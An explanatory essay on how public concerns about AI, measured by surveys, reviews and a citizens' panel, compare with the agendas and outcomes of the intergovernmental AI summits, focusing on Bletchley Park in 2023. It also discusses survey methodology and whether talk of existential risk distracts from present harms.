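# Public Concerns about AI and the Agendas of the AI Safety Summits

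## The summits and the ways of finding out what people think

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings that the British government began in November 2023 with two days of talks at Bletchley Park. Governments have met about once a year since, each time in a different country. Ministers and heads of government attend, along with the chiefs of large AI companies, researchers and some campaign groups. The first meeting dealt mainly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and with the danger that people might misuse these models or lose control of them. Later hosts turned to jobs, culture, investment and development.

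Most of the people who will live with the results of the AI safety summits have never attended one. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) complained in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* that elite dialogues and expert opinion repeatedly make headlines while the public's views get less attention. Comparing the summits' agendas with public concerns takes some care, because the summits keep changing and researchers use several quite different methods to ask people what they think.

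The summits to date, and the next one, are these:

- November 2023, Bletchley Park: the AI Safety Summit, on the safe development of frontier AI. The hosts planned for about 100 participants, and the UK government, in its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), counted about 150.
- May 2024, Seoul and partly online: the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and Britain ran together, on safety, innovation and inclusivity. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed the closing statement, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.
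- February 2025, Paris: the AI Action Summit, with India as co-chair. The French foreign ministry, in *AI Action Summit* (2025), announced five themes: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. More than 1,000 people came, from over 100 countries, by the count of the Washington think tank CSIS in *France’s AI Action Summit*.
- February 2026, New Delhi: the India AI Impact Summit, on "People, Planet and Progress". Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, give a figure of 600,000 recorded participants.
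- June 2027, Geneva: the Geneva AI Summit, for which the theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", as the Swiss Federal Office of Communications announced in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

The attendance figures count different groups. The Bletchley figure counts people who took part in the talks. New Delhi was the first summit open to people without an invitation, and the great majority of its 600,000 attendees cannot have taken part in any negotiation.

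### Who sets the agenda, and what comes out

The host country sets each summit's agenda. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo by some thirty researchers, describes a series with no permanent secretariat or founding organisation. The annual UN climate conferences, by contrast, are organised by a secretariat that a treaty created. So each AI summit's host picks the topics and draws up the guest list, and the main focus has largely followed that country's priorities. France, for instance, wanted to attract money to its AI sector, and CSIS thought the large guest list in Paris helped with that, even though it made agreement harder. An update to the memo eighteen months later (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) reported that hosts still drove the agendas and the secretariat was still ad hoc.

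Summit hosts do consult, but they make the main decisions early. The French foreign ministry had a steering committee of some 30 countries and institutions, and more than 800 people from companies, public bodies, universities and campaign groups joined its contact groups from the summer of 2024. The British government published its five objectives eight weeks before Bletchley. Switzerland's cabinet, the Federal Council, settled the direction of the Geneva meeting ten months ahead (*Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). An opinion that reaches the host after that point can still change a sentence in a declaration, but it probably comes too late to change what the ministers discuss.

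Summits mostly produce texts and promises. Governments sign declarations, which are not binding. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries and the EU had agreed the Bletchley Declaration, and 61 countries and regional blocs signed the Paris text. India's public broadcaster News On AIR (2026) reported that 88 countries and organisations backed the New Delhi text, which Business Today, in *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026), described as resting on voluntary, non-binding guidelines. Companies also make promises at summits. In Seoul, 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which developers publish frameworks explaining how they will measure the risks of their models.

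The summits' most concrete results are institutions. Britain used Bletchley to launch an AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests models, and the United States announced one too, as CSIS noted in *The AI Seoul Summit*. Six months later, ten governments and the EU agreed to start an international network of such institutes, Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Bletchley also led to an international scientific report on AI safety under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

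People disagree about how much the summits achieve. In their memo, Velasco and colleagues say the summits strengthened safety teams inside AI companies and gave the EU commitments to build on in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that voluntary schemes "can create the illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. The memo drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, so a somewhat favourable view is to be expected, though outsiders can check its claim about the EU code. On either view, a changed line in a declaration is a weak result until a government or company acts on it.

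### Four tests of reflection

Someone who asks whether the summits reflect people's concerns could mean any of four things:

1. Agenda: did the summit take up the concern at all?
2. Rank: did the concern stand as high at the summit as it does with the public?
3. Presence: were citizens in the room?
4. Influence: did anything citizens said change an outcome?

A hypothetical case shows that good survey data and public participation don't guarantee that a summit will prioritise people's main concern or change its declaration at their request. Before a government hosts an AI summit, a good survey asks its residents which of six AI risks worries them most. Job losses come first, with 45%, and cyberattacks come fifth, with 6%. Seven of the summit's ten sessions deal with cyberattacks and one with jobs. The organisers choose twelve residents by lottery to attend both days, and on the second afternoon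 the residents read out a request that governments pay for retraining. Ministers applaud, but officials settled the declaration a week earlier and publish it unchanged.

This summit passes on agenda and presence. It fails on influence and also on rank, since the public's main worry got a tenth of the programme. The host could still truthfully tell reporters that the summit discussed jobs and that citizens took part. If a different host invited no citizens but read the survey in time and moved five sessions from cyberattacks to jobs, that summit would fail on presence and do well on everything else.

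The agenda test is the easiest to apply, because hosts publish their programmes, and the easiest to pass, because almost any worry fits somewhere under "trust in AI" or "people". The AI Now Institute suspected that the New Delhi themes were broad on purpose. Rank takes more judgement, because it has to be inferred from the number of sessions, the space in the final text, and where the money went. Influence is the hardest to show, since agreement does not prove it. If the public wants governments to test AI models and governments then agree to test them, they may have planned to do so all along. Showing influence requires a draft from before the citizens spoke and a text from after, or an official who explains the change.

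"Citizens" here means members of the public who take part on their own behalf. Civil society means charities, unions, campaign groups and similar bodies. Experts are people whose work is to study or build AI, or to study its effects. The British government dealt with the three groups separately when it prepared for Bletchley, as its introductory guide *AI Safety Summit* (2023) shows. Learned societies, a research institute and a trade body held workshops that informed the planning. The technology secretary met civil society groups at a roundtable. The public got two question-and-answer sessions on social media and a livestream of the speeches.

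Critics of the summits often treat the first two groups as one. The AI Now Institute objects that the second day is always a closed meeting of governments and industry with hardly any civil society present. This complaint is fair, but it is about organisations. Organisations have advantages that no randomly chosen resident can match. A union, for example, knows its trade and will still be there in five years to check on a promise. But its priorities are those of its members and staff, who are not a random sample of the public. Experts can tell a minister what a model is able to do, but this gives them no special knowledge of what people want done about it.

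### Four kinds of evidence

So what do people want? Researchers have four main ways to find out, and each answers a somewhat different question.

In a probability survey, the pollster selects people by chance from the whole population, for example by generating random telephone numbers or writing to random addresses, so nobody can volunteer. This lets the pollster estimate how common a view is, within a known error, and whether it is spreading if the question is repeated. Many people refuse to take part, so pollsters weight the answers to match the population on traits such as age and education, but this corrects only for the differences they know about. Probability surveys also provide little information about why people hold their views. For example, Dreksler and colleagues found that more people worry about AI's effect on employment overall than on their own livelihoods, but the percentages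 don't explain the gap.

An opt-in survey uses a panel of people who signed themselves up, often for a small reward. It is quick and cheap, and it works reasonably well for experiments that show each half of the panel a different wording. But it can badly misestimate how many people hold a view. For this reason, Max Roser of Our World in Data (2026) left such polls out of a comparison of American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. He cited an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%.

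An open consultation lets anyone submit proposals or vote on them. It is good at finding ideas that pollsters would not have thought to list, and it can show which proposals divide the participants. But participants choose to take part, and an organisation with a mailing list can recruit many more. If 80% of them back a proposal, that doesn't show how much of the country backs it.

The fourth kind is the mini-public, a small group that organisers choose by lottery (sortition), usually with some balancing by age, sex and region. Its members deliberate, which means they learn about the question, hear evidence and debate it before giving a judgement. A larger mini-public that meets over several days and issues recommendations is called a citizens' assembly. One that judges an event or a proposal made by other people is called a deliberative review. Eleven people carried out a deliberative review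 of the Bletchley summit.

Eleven is a very small number, and some arithmetic shows what follows from that. Suppose a share p of the population holds some view and a pollster draws n people at random. From one draw to the next, the share in the sample will vary around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). This is largest when opinion splits evenly, where p(1−p) is 0.25, so pollsters take 0.25 as the worst case. About 95% of draws land within 1.96 standard deviations of the truth, which gives the usual formula:

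margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(0.25/n)

One of the polls in Roser's comparison reached 1,397 American adults by telephone. For a sample that size, the formula gives a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points either way, though the real margin is somewhat wider because weighting adds error. For 11 people, the formula gives about 30 points. If six of the eleven favour a ban on some use of AI, the share in the population could be anywhere from about 25% to 84%. The normal curve behind the formula is a rough fit for so few people, but an exact calculation gives nearly the same range, 23% to 83%.

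Small groups miss some fears too. If one person in ten has a particular fear, there is a 31% chance (0.9 to the power of 11) that none of eleven randomly chosen people has it.

A small panel cannot measure how common a view is, even when its members are unanimous. If all eleven agreed, the exact calculation would put the share in the population at 72% or more, but that assumes eleven independent answers from people typical of the population. The members of a mini-public have spent days talking to one another and have learned things that the rest of the population has not. A small panel is better than a telephone poll for other purposes. Members can give their reasons, question an expert and say whether the answer satisfied them. They can also change their minds, and an observer can see which piece of evidence persuaded them. A large assembly offers the same advantages with less risk of missing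 a minority view, though its conclusions are still those of people who have studied the question.

The formula covers only random error, and a larger sample does not reduce bias. The two polls on the Holocaust differed by 17 points. Even with the worst-case figure of 0.25, chance could produce an error that large only in a sample of about 33 people or fewer. Opt-in polls commonly have hundreds or thousands of respondents, so the error in the opt-in poll almost certainly came from who answered and how.

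### How the question moves the answer

Even with a perfect sample, a poll's results depend on how the question is phrased. Roser compared five American surveys from 2026, all using probability samples, to see how much the phrasing mattered. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In its survey, 37% answered equally both and only 9% answered more excited. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 34% chose good. A real change in mood between one spring and early summer could hardly explain most of that difference. Many people have mixed feelings and pick a side only when the survey offers no middle option.

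Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, and that agreement across different wordings is better evidence than any single percentage. But the ratio was more than five to one in Pew's survey and about three to two in Quinnipiac's, so a campaigner and a company could each quote a sound poll and leave very different impressions.

Dreksler and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale when they reviewed the research on attitudes to AI. Small changes in terminology produced very different answers. So did the time span in questions about automation, where some pollsters asked about the next five years and others about a lifetime. They knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI. Pew's question comes close, but even that has changed slightly. In 2021 Pew introduced it with a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence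 computer programs". Pew treats the answers from before and after the change as one trend.

A question about concern and excitement measures a general mood, and no host could build a programme from it. The rank test, which compares the order of a summit's priorities with the public's, therefore also requires surveys in which people had to choose between risks. The results of such surveys depend a good deal on which risks the pollster listed.

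## Bletchley Park, 2023: the first summit's agenda and public opinion at the time

Between August and October 2023, pollsters surveyed more than 16,000 people about AI, most of them for the British government. The hosts of the first summit therefore had plenty of evidence about public opinion, although much of it arrived after they had settled the programme.

### What people feared

The largest survey covered Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The polling company Deltapoll interviewed about 1,100 adults online in each country from 9 to 13 October for a British government unit, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* reports the results. Online polls usually rely on opt-in panels, so small differences between the countries mean little.

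Between 59% of respondents (in Japan) and 76% (in Britain and Singapore) agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI. Majorities in all nine countries, including 62% in Britain, supported a government-backed institute to evaluate AI. In nearly every country, more than half of respondents were worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI helping someone to design biological weapons, and humans losing control of AI.

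Deltapoll also asked whether people agreed with a statement that AI scientists and company chiefs had signed in May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea. No more than 13% disagreed in any country, so nearly half of Germans took neither side. People who supported the statement were not necessarily in countries that were pessimistic about AI, since South Koreans also tended to think that it had more benefits than risks, as did Italians and Singaporeans. In the other six countries, the largest group thought the risks were greater.

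These figures show some public support for the summit's subject, but not how it ranked against worries such as unemployment. A regular tracker survey by the same government unit is better for that comparison. The polling company Savanta interviewed 4,225 British adults online for it in August 2023, plus 209 people with very little digital experience by telephone. According to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI*, the risks to society that people named most often were that AI would take people's jobs (45%), that it would erode human creativity and problem-solving (35%), and that humans would lose control of it (34%).

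This is probably the best evidence from 2023 of how people ranked their concerns, and it poses a problem for both sides of the argument that followed. Jobs came first, and the summit hardly addressed them. But loss of control, which many campaigners described as a preoccupation of the technology industry, came third, just behind creativity. Publicity may explain part of its high ranking. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation thought that existential risks were widely recognised because people had heard so much about them in the preceding months. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports a sudden rise, after six years of tracking, in the number of Britons who counted AI among the top threats to human survival.

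The order of concerns changes when people are asked about their own lives. Between July and October, the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2023) asked adults in Great Britain how AI might affect them negatively, and let them choose several answers. It found that 72% chose the use of their personal data without consent, 68% chose difficulty in telling whether news was fake, and 60% chose a greater chance of cyber crime. Of those in work, 32% thought AI could put their job at risk. Among respondents who explained in their own words why they expected no benefit from AI, distrust of companies was a common theme. One expected firms to use it "to make money for shareholders or to cut costs".

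The news site PoliticsHome asked what governments should discuss at Bletchley. Its pollster, Savanta, offered 2,060 people across the UK six areas of possible harm from the government's policy paper on AI: human rights, personal safety, fairness, privacy and agency, societal wellbeing, and national security. *Public Supports AI Safety Summit* reports that national security came first, with 31%. An even split would have given each option about 17%, so this is real support for a summit about security. It is weak evidence that people preferred security to employment, because job losses were not on the list. When Savanta asked separately about particular harms, 73% were concerned about crime and online safety and 70% about employment prospects.

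In the same poll, 76% thought it important that Britain held the summit, and 73% thought it important that China attended, which several Conservative MPs had opposed. But only 38% trusted the government to make policies that would limit the risks of AI. 55% thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy, while 19% thought charities and civil society did.

The general mood in 2023 is harder to determine. Savanta's poll for PoliticsHome found that 39% expected AI to have a positive effect on British society and the economy and 24% a negative one. Two months earlier, the same company's tracker survey for the government had found 14% positive and 25% negative. The tracker used a scale from 0 to 10 and counted only 8 and above as positive, and 58% of people gave scores in the middle. The two results therefore don't show that the public had become more optimistic by the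 autumn. The ONS offered "equal benefits and risks" as an answer, and 43% chose it, while 28% saw more risks and 14% more benefits.

Campaigners also commissioned polls. YouGov surveyed British voters on 18 and 19 October for Control AI, a group that wants strict limits on advanced AI. *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* reports 60% support for preventing superintelligent AI and 78% for a global watchdog. Control AI has an interest in high numbers for such measures, but the most popular proposal in its poll, with 86%, was a ban on deepfakes (faked images, audio or video of real people), which were already in circulation.

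### A review of thirty studies

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023), written for policymakers at the summit, reviews the evidence on public attitudes available just before it. It covers 14 representative surveys, nine deliberative exercises, six sets of interviews or focus groups and one project in which members of the public did the research. Most of the studies were British. The Institute described the review as rapid and did not claim to have found all the relevant evidence.

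The main result was that people judge each use of AI separately. In one national survey, nine out of ten people thought using AI to detect cancer risk was beneficial, but 64% were concerned that employers would rely on it too heavily, over professional judgement, when recruiting. People tended to object when software replaced human judgement in decisions that seriously affect someone's life, such as who gets a job or a welfare payment. They wanted to know how these decisions were made and to be able to appeal against them. Across the studies, the Institute also found that people consistently wanted independent regulation with "teeth", had little trust in companies to regulate themselves, and wanted to have a say.

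The Institute was only partly right to suggest that policymakers' attention, "for example in national security", did not match the public's main concerns. National security topped Savanta's list only days later, and most people in Deltapoll's survey were worried about weapons and cyberattacks. The studies in the review mostly dealt with technologies that people could already encounter, such as facial recognition, smart speakers and targeted advertising, and the Institute acknowledged that they had not necessarily asked about "safety". People answering questions about a care robot have no reason to mention biological weapons. The review is good evidence of what people object to in the AI around them, but it doesn't show how they would weigh those objections against a catastrophe.

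### The programme

On 4 September, the UK government published five objectives for the summit: to agree on the risks of frontier AI and the need for action; to set up a process for countries to work together on these risks; to settle what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer; to find areas for joint research, including how to test what models can do; and to show how safe development would let people use AI for good. In its introductory guide, the government named two risks to focus on: misuse, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control.

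Deltapoll started work five weeks after the objectives came out and finished interviewing three days before the UK government published the programme on 16 October, so the survey can hardly have shaped either. The government released the results on 27 October, a day after the prime minister announced an AI Safety Institute of the kind Deltapoll had asked about. It looks as though officials wanted to know whether people would support plans that were already well advanced. However, officials could have had the jobs figure from the August tracker before they drew up the list of sessions.

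Participants spent most of the first day in eight roundtables. Four dealt with risks, and the chairs' reports on them are in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023):

- Misuse. François-Philippe Champagne, a Canadian minister, reported that the newest models made it slightly easier for unskilled attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons.
- Unpredictable advances. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported that the promise of benefits was no reason to skip or rush safety tests, and that nobody can withdraw a dangerous open model after its release.
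- Loss of control. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, reported that existing models posed no existential risk but that nobody could rule one out for future models. Her group thought that governments might need to restrict or even pause some development.
- Effects on society. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University reported on elections, crime, online safety and inequality. Her group saw a threat to democracy and civil rights and wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply to AI.

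The other four roundtables were about what AI developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do in response. A panel on AI in education closed the day.

So one of the four risk sessions had to cover nearly everything that people in Britain associated with AI in daily life. Its agenda included crime and online safety, which was the top worry in Savanta's poll, and bias, but not unemployment. The programme does not contain the word "jobs", and the introductory guide listed mass automation among the subjects that governments should deal with elsewhere.

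On the second day Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met a smaller group. The statement *Safety Testing* (2023) lists its members as ten countries, the EU and ten technology businesses, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. China is not listed. The group agreed that governments would help to test the next generation of models before release. This was the summit's most practical result, and large majorities in Deltapoll's survey had wanted something like it. However, the companies' agreement was voluntary, and respondents had asked for "independent experts". It is unclear whether they would consider a government institute independent.

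Technology ministers and officials met in parallel and discussed priorities up to 2028, the use of deepfakes in elections, and areas where AI was already doing some good, such as fraud detection and cancer diagnosis. The strongest statements in the notes the UK government published afterwards are about elections. Many countries were due to vote in 2024, and participants thought governments and industry needed to act together quickly to address deepfakes. On this issue, the second day came closer to the public's concerns than the first, since fake news ranked second in the ONS survey.

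### The Declaration

On 1 November the countries agreed a joint text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The third of its ten paragraphs covers risks in daily life. The signatories recognise that "bias mitigation, privacy and data protection needs to be addressed", along with human rights, fairness and transparency, among other issues. They call all of these issues "critically important", but promise only to welcome the work of other international bodies on them.

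Six of the ten paragraphs in the Bletchley Declaration mention frontier AI. The signatories see a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and say the companies that develop them have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. The declaration's agenda focuses on frontier risk. It calls for countries to identify the risks together, build a scientific understanding of them, and develop national policies that include tests and more openness from companies. The countries also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. The declaration mentions employment once, in a list of areas where AI is already in use.

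The Declaration includes data protection, disinformation and bias, but it poorly reflects how highly the public ranked these concerns. The ONS had found that data misuse was the most common personal worry about AI, yet the signatories gave it only a few words in a list.

The Declaration plays down a disagreement among participants. The UK government's chair's summary recorded "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised". On both days, participants called for governments to tackle existing harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks, and several wanted the companies' voluntary promises put on a legal footing in due course. Some of the pressure for a broader summit therefore came from the participants themselves.

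### The guest list

Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, said attendance was limited to about 100 participants because the venue was small, according to Verdict. The introductory guide instead cited the need for a focused discussion. Shortly before the opening, the UK government published a list of 120 confirmed governments and organisations: 27 foreign governments, seven international bodies, 40 from industry, and 46 from academia and civil society.

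By that count industry had a third of the places and was outnumbered by academics and civil society. But most of the 46 organisations in that combined category were universities, research institutes and think tanks, and several specialised in frontier risk, such as the Centre for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center. Groups that campaign about existing harms also attended, including the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute. No trade union was on the list, although jobs had just ranked as the public's greatest worry in the tracker. Individual members of the public had no place at the summit either, though eleven met the same week as an independent panel to review it.

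The UK government held events before the summit for people who were not invited to it. It counted 24 in its summary and described them as "an ambitious and truly inclusive public dialogue". The partners were the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, the trade body techUK, the Founders Forum and the British Standards Institution. There were also meetings with chief executives, venture capital firms and think tanks. Hundreds of people took part, mainly business leaders, academics and representatives of organisations. Members of the public could take part only in the online question sessions.

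By its own account, the summary combines views that many participants held with points that a single person made, and officials did not try to find out whether there was a shared position. It therefore does not show how many people raised job losses, or who they were. The invited groups raised much the same concerns as those in the polls: deepfakes, fraud, bias, and employment, especially in the creative industries. Participants broadly agreed with the government's choice of frontier risks and added others. Some said the government should hear the public's views before responding to recent advances in AI.

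The government had said that the results of four main workshops would feed directly into its planning. Two of them, at techUK on 17 October and at the Royal Society on 25 October, took place after it had published the programme, which limited what they could contribute.

More information does not reliably make people more favourable to AI, and for some uses it may make them less so. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's review, people with degrees and people who felt well informed about technology were less likely than others to see facial recognition or automated eligibility decisions as beneficial. This casts some doubt on the suggestion, in the summary of these events, that more government communication about the benefits of AI would help with the public "scepticism and fears" holding back its adoption.

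### The open letter

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter calling the event "a missed opportunity". The TUC, the British federation of trade unions, organised the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories included the main American, European and international union federations, Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and Mozilla.

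They objected to a closed event at which the companies that build frontier systems were helping to shape the rules for them, while the communities and workers most affected by AI were excluded. They also objected to the summit's subject. For millions of people, they wrote, the harms of AI are "felt in the here and now", as when an algorithm fires a worker, a lender profiles an applicant by postcode, or the police rely on discredited software to predict crime. They argued that dealing with these problems would lay the foundations for managing future risks.

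That last argument is stronger than it may look, because it doesn't require anyone to dismiss extreme risk. A government that can't find out why a welfare algorithm rejected a claimant, or make the supplier correct it, will struggle with a far more capable system from a far more powerful company. Before the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute made the related point that, in its research, the risks of AI depended on where people used a system, not just on its technical capabilities, so a system far behind the frontier could still do unexpected harm in a new setting. Andrew Strait, an associate director of the Institute, had already objected to the word "frontier" in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, calling it "an undefinable moving-target term" that leaves existing models out of governance. The objection has some force, since people will still be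 using today's frontier model in two years, when it will be ordinary.

In a speech the week before the summit, Prime Minister Sunak listed tackling benefit fraud among the good uses of AI in the public sector. Damini Satija of Amnesty International replied that he was ignoring research showing that such systems discriminate and that officials often misuse them. This kind of use also worried people in the studies the Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed.

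The letter reflected public opinion on the influence of large companies, with 55% in Savanta's poll agreeing. It was also right that many people were thinking about jobs, data and unfair decisions. Its treatment of extreme risk as remote speculation matched public opinion less well, because a third of the public had named loss of control as a risk to society. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* quotes Abby Burke of Open Rights Group, who said that the signatories represented the interests of millions of people. Unions do have millions of members, but nobody had asked those members to rank the risks of AI.

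The charge of exclusion also needs a small correction, because two of the letter's signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, were on the guest list. The letter is better read as a complaint about the balance of the guest list, and about unions in particular, than as a claim that the government had excluded every critic.

### Why the government chose frontier risk

Ministers had heard much of this criticism before the letter arrived, and Sunak (2023) gave their fullest answer in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society on 26 October. He presented the government's analysis of the risks, which included an assessment by the intelligence services, and warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. He thought it unlikely that humanity would lose control of AI completely, and some experts thought it would never happen. He told listeners that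 they need not lose sleep over it. But he argued that the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act even on a small chance, especially when many of the biggest developers were giving the same warning.

Sunak also argued that only governments could properly assess a danger to national security, since they have the secret intelligence and the duty to protect their citizens. At that time only the companies were testing their models for safety, and he said that they should not be "marking their own homework". An employment tribunal can deal with an unfair dismissal, and a data protection authority with a leaked file, but in 2023 hardly any public body could have tested how much a new model would help someone build a weapon.

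A further reason was the division of labour between international bodies. The government wrote in its introductory guide that it did not mean to minimise misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but that existing international processes and national policies were the best place to address them. The OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 were all working on AI already. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, British officials argued that these bodies either concentrated on other aspects of AI or brought together a different set of countries, and that countries from every region were not yet discussing frontier safety together. In *What does the future of AI look like?*, Clifford later described misuse and loss of control as the two biggest potential risks "for the global community". On this view, a summit should address problems that no country can handle alone.

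This is a good argument for holding a meeting about frontier risk. It is less convincing as an answer to people who were worried about their jobs or their data, because it depends on the other processes addressing those concerns. Sunak said in the same speech that Britain would not "rush to regulate", whereas the Ada Lovelace Institute had found a steady demand for regulation. The other bodies also did not all have the summit's standing, since an OECD working group rarely attracts a prime minister, technology billionaires and the world's press.

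In *After the Summit*, an early assessment from outside government, Hawes and Hall (2023) took a position between the two camps. They thought it reasonable to argue that existing harms should have been part of the core programme, and to suspect that large technology companies had influenced the choice of subject. But they considered international work on long-term risk a gain in itself, one that no other forum seemed about to deliver, and they saw no clear sign that it had held back cooperation on more immediate problems. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, had a stake in the other forums, having just joined the UN's advisory body on AI. The two found it much harder to defend the absence of so many organisations that work on human rights and with poorer communities.

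### Does talk of extreme risk crowd out present harms?

Much of the dispute rested on the assumption, which nobody had properly tested in 2023, that a government that talks about extinction will talk less about discrimination. The letter's signatories wrote as if this were true, and many others said so outright. Computer Weekly reported that a panel of experts at the Royal Society's own event before the summit complained that the recent emphasis on existential risk had taken the focus away from harms that were already happening. In June, *Nature*'s editors had asked people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

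Two political scientists at the University of Zurich have since done so, at least for newspaper readers. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research, and the samples were balanced by gender and political ideology.

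Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms, or its benefits. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. The control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be, with some differences between the three experiments. If talk of catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about catastrophic risks should have rated the immediate harms lower than the control group did.

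The headlines about catastrophic risks led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18 points. Reading something alarming about AI may make people slightly more wary of AI in general.

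In the second experiment, however, readers of the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies. Because a few of so many tests will look significant by chance, they also reported adjusted figures, and the adjusted p-value for this result was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. They asked again in the third and largest experiment and found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, well within the range of chance. These results suggest that a distraction effect on readers is small, if it exists at all.

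The participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study also gave the letter some support on its main subject. In every group, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophic ones, and more likely to do so, though they expected the two to have about equal impact. Reading about extinction did not change these views. The participants would probably have wanted the Bletchley programme to spend more time on bias, misinformation and job losses than it did.

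The experiments measured readers' concern, not government priorities. A reader can worry about both long-term and present risks, but a summit has a fixed number of sessions, so each hour on loss of control leaves ministers less time for unemployment. Participants also gave their ratings after reading only five headlines, far less exposure than months of speeches and news coverage. The University of Zurich quotes Emma Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" happen at the expense of present problems, which allows that it sometimes could. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, takes the results as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves the question open for institutions, including what they fund and which experts they consult.

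The evidence on whether frontier risk crowded out other concerns within governments in 2023 is mixed. In September Britain renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and it had put £100 million into that work, which suggests that frontier risk was becoming a higher priority for the government. Yet the new AI Safety Institute was also to look at bias and misinformation. Two days before the summit the White House issued an executive order on AI that dealt with civil rights and the effects on workers as well as with safety, and negotiators at the Council of Europe were drafting a treaty on AI and human rights. Governments were evidently able to work on both kinds of concern in the same week. Nobody can observe the summit that Britain might have held instead. Frontier risk did crowd out other concerns during the two days at Bletchley, where sessions were scarce, but there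 is no good evidence that it did so beyond the summit.

### Requests from the roundtables

At the summit, Schaake's group on the effects of AI on society asked governments to "actively seek to include a wide cross section of citizens", including young people, and suggested seats on official advisory boards. This was one of six recommendations, and the group did not say how governments should choose the citizens or what powers those citizens would have.

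The other request came from the roundtable on science, chaired by Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser. She ended her report by saying that scientists and officials needed to hear from the public, and that "there are many voices that need to be heard and amplified". Most of the report is technical. Her group wanted new kinds of models designed to be safe from the start, off switches that nobody can remove, and tests that would let policymakers see whether a system is safe, with the burden of proof on the companies that sell it. The group also warned against the concentration of power that people had seen with the internet. The government published the report the same day, with a note that it was not a statement of government policy.

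## The People's Panel on AI: eleven citizens review the first summit

McLean and the other chairs gave their conclusions in a session that the UK government streamed online. The next day, 2 November, eleven members of the public watched the recording in London. The group, called the People's Panel on AI, spent four days that week following the summit from outside, questioning experts, and working out what they wanted governments and companies to do about AI.

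Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for communities to have more say over data and AI, set up the panel. It had just helped to organise the open letter to Sunak. Tim Davies, its research director, had the idea about six weeks before the summit. In *People's Panel on AI Progress Update*, Davies (2023) argued that if AI is going to affect everyone, then industry, government and elite institutions should not be the only ones shaping the debate. He couldn't get a panel into the summit, which was by invitation only, but the government planned to publish documents and webcasts, and a week of public talks called the AI Fringe was taking place in London at the same time. Milltown Partners, a communications firm, ran the Fringe to include subjects and people that the official programme left out.

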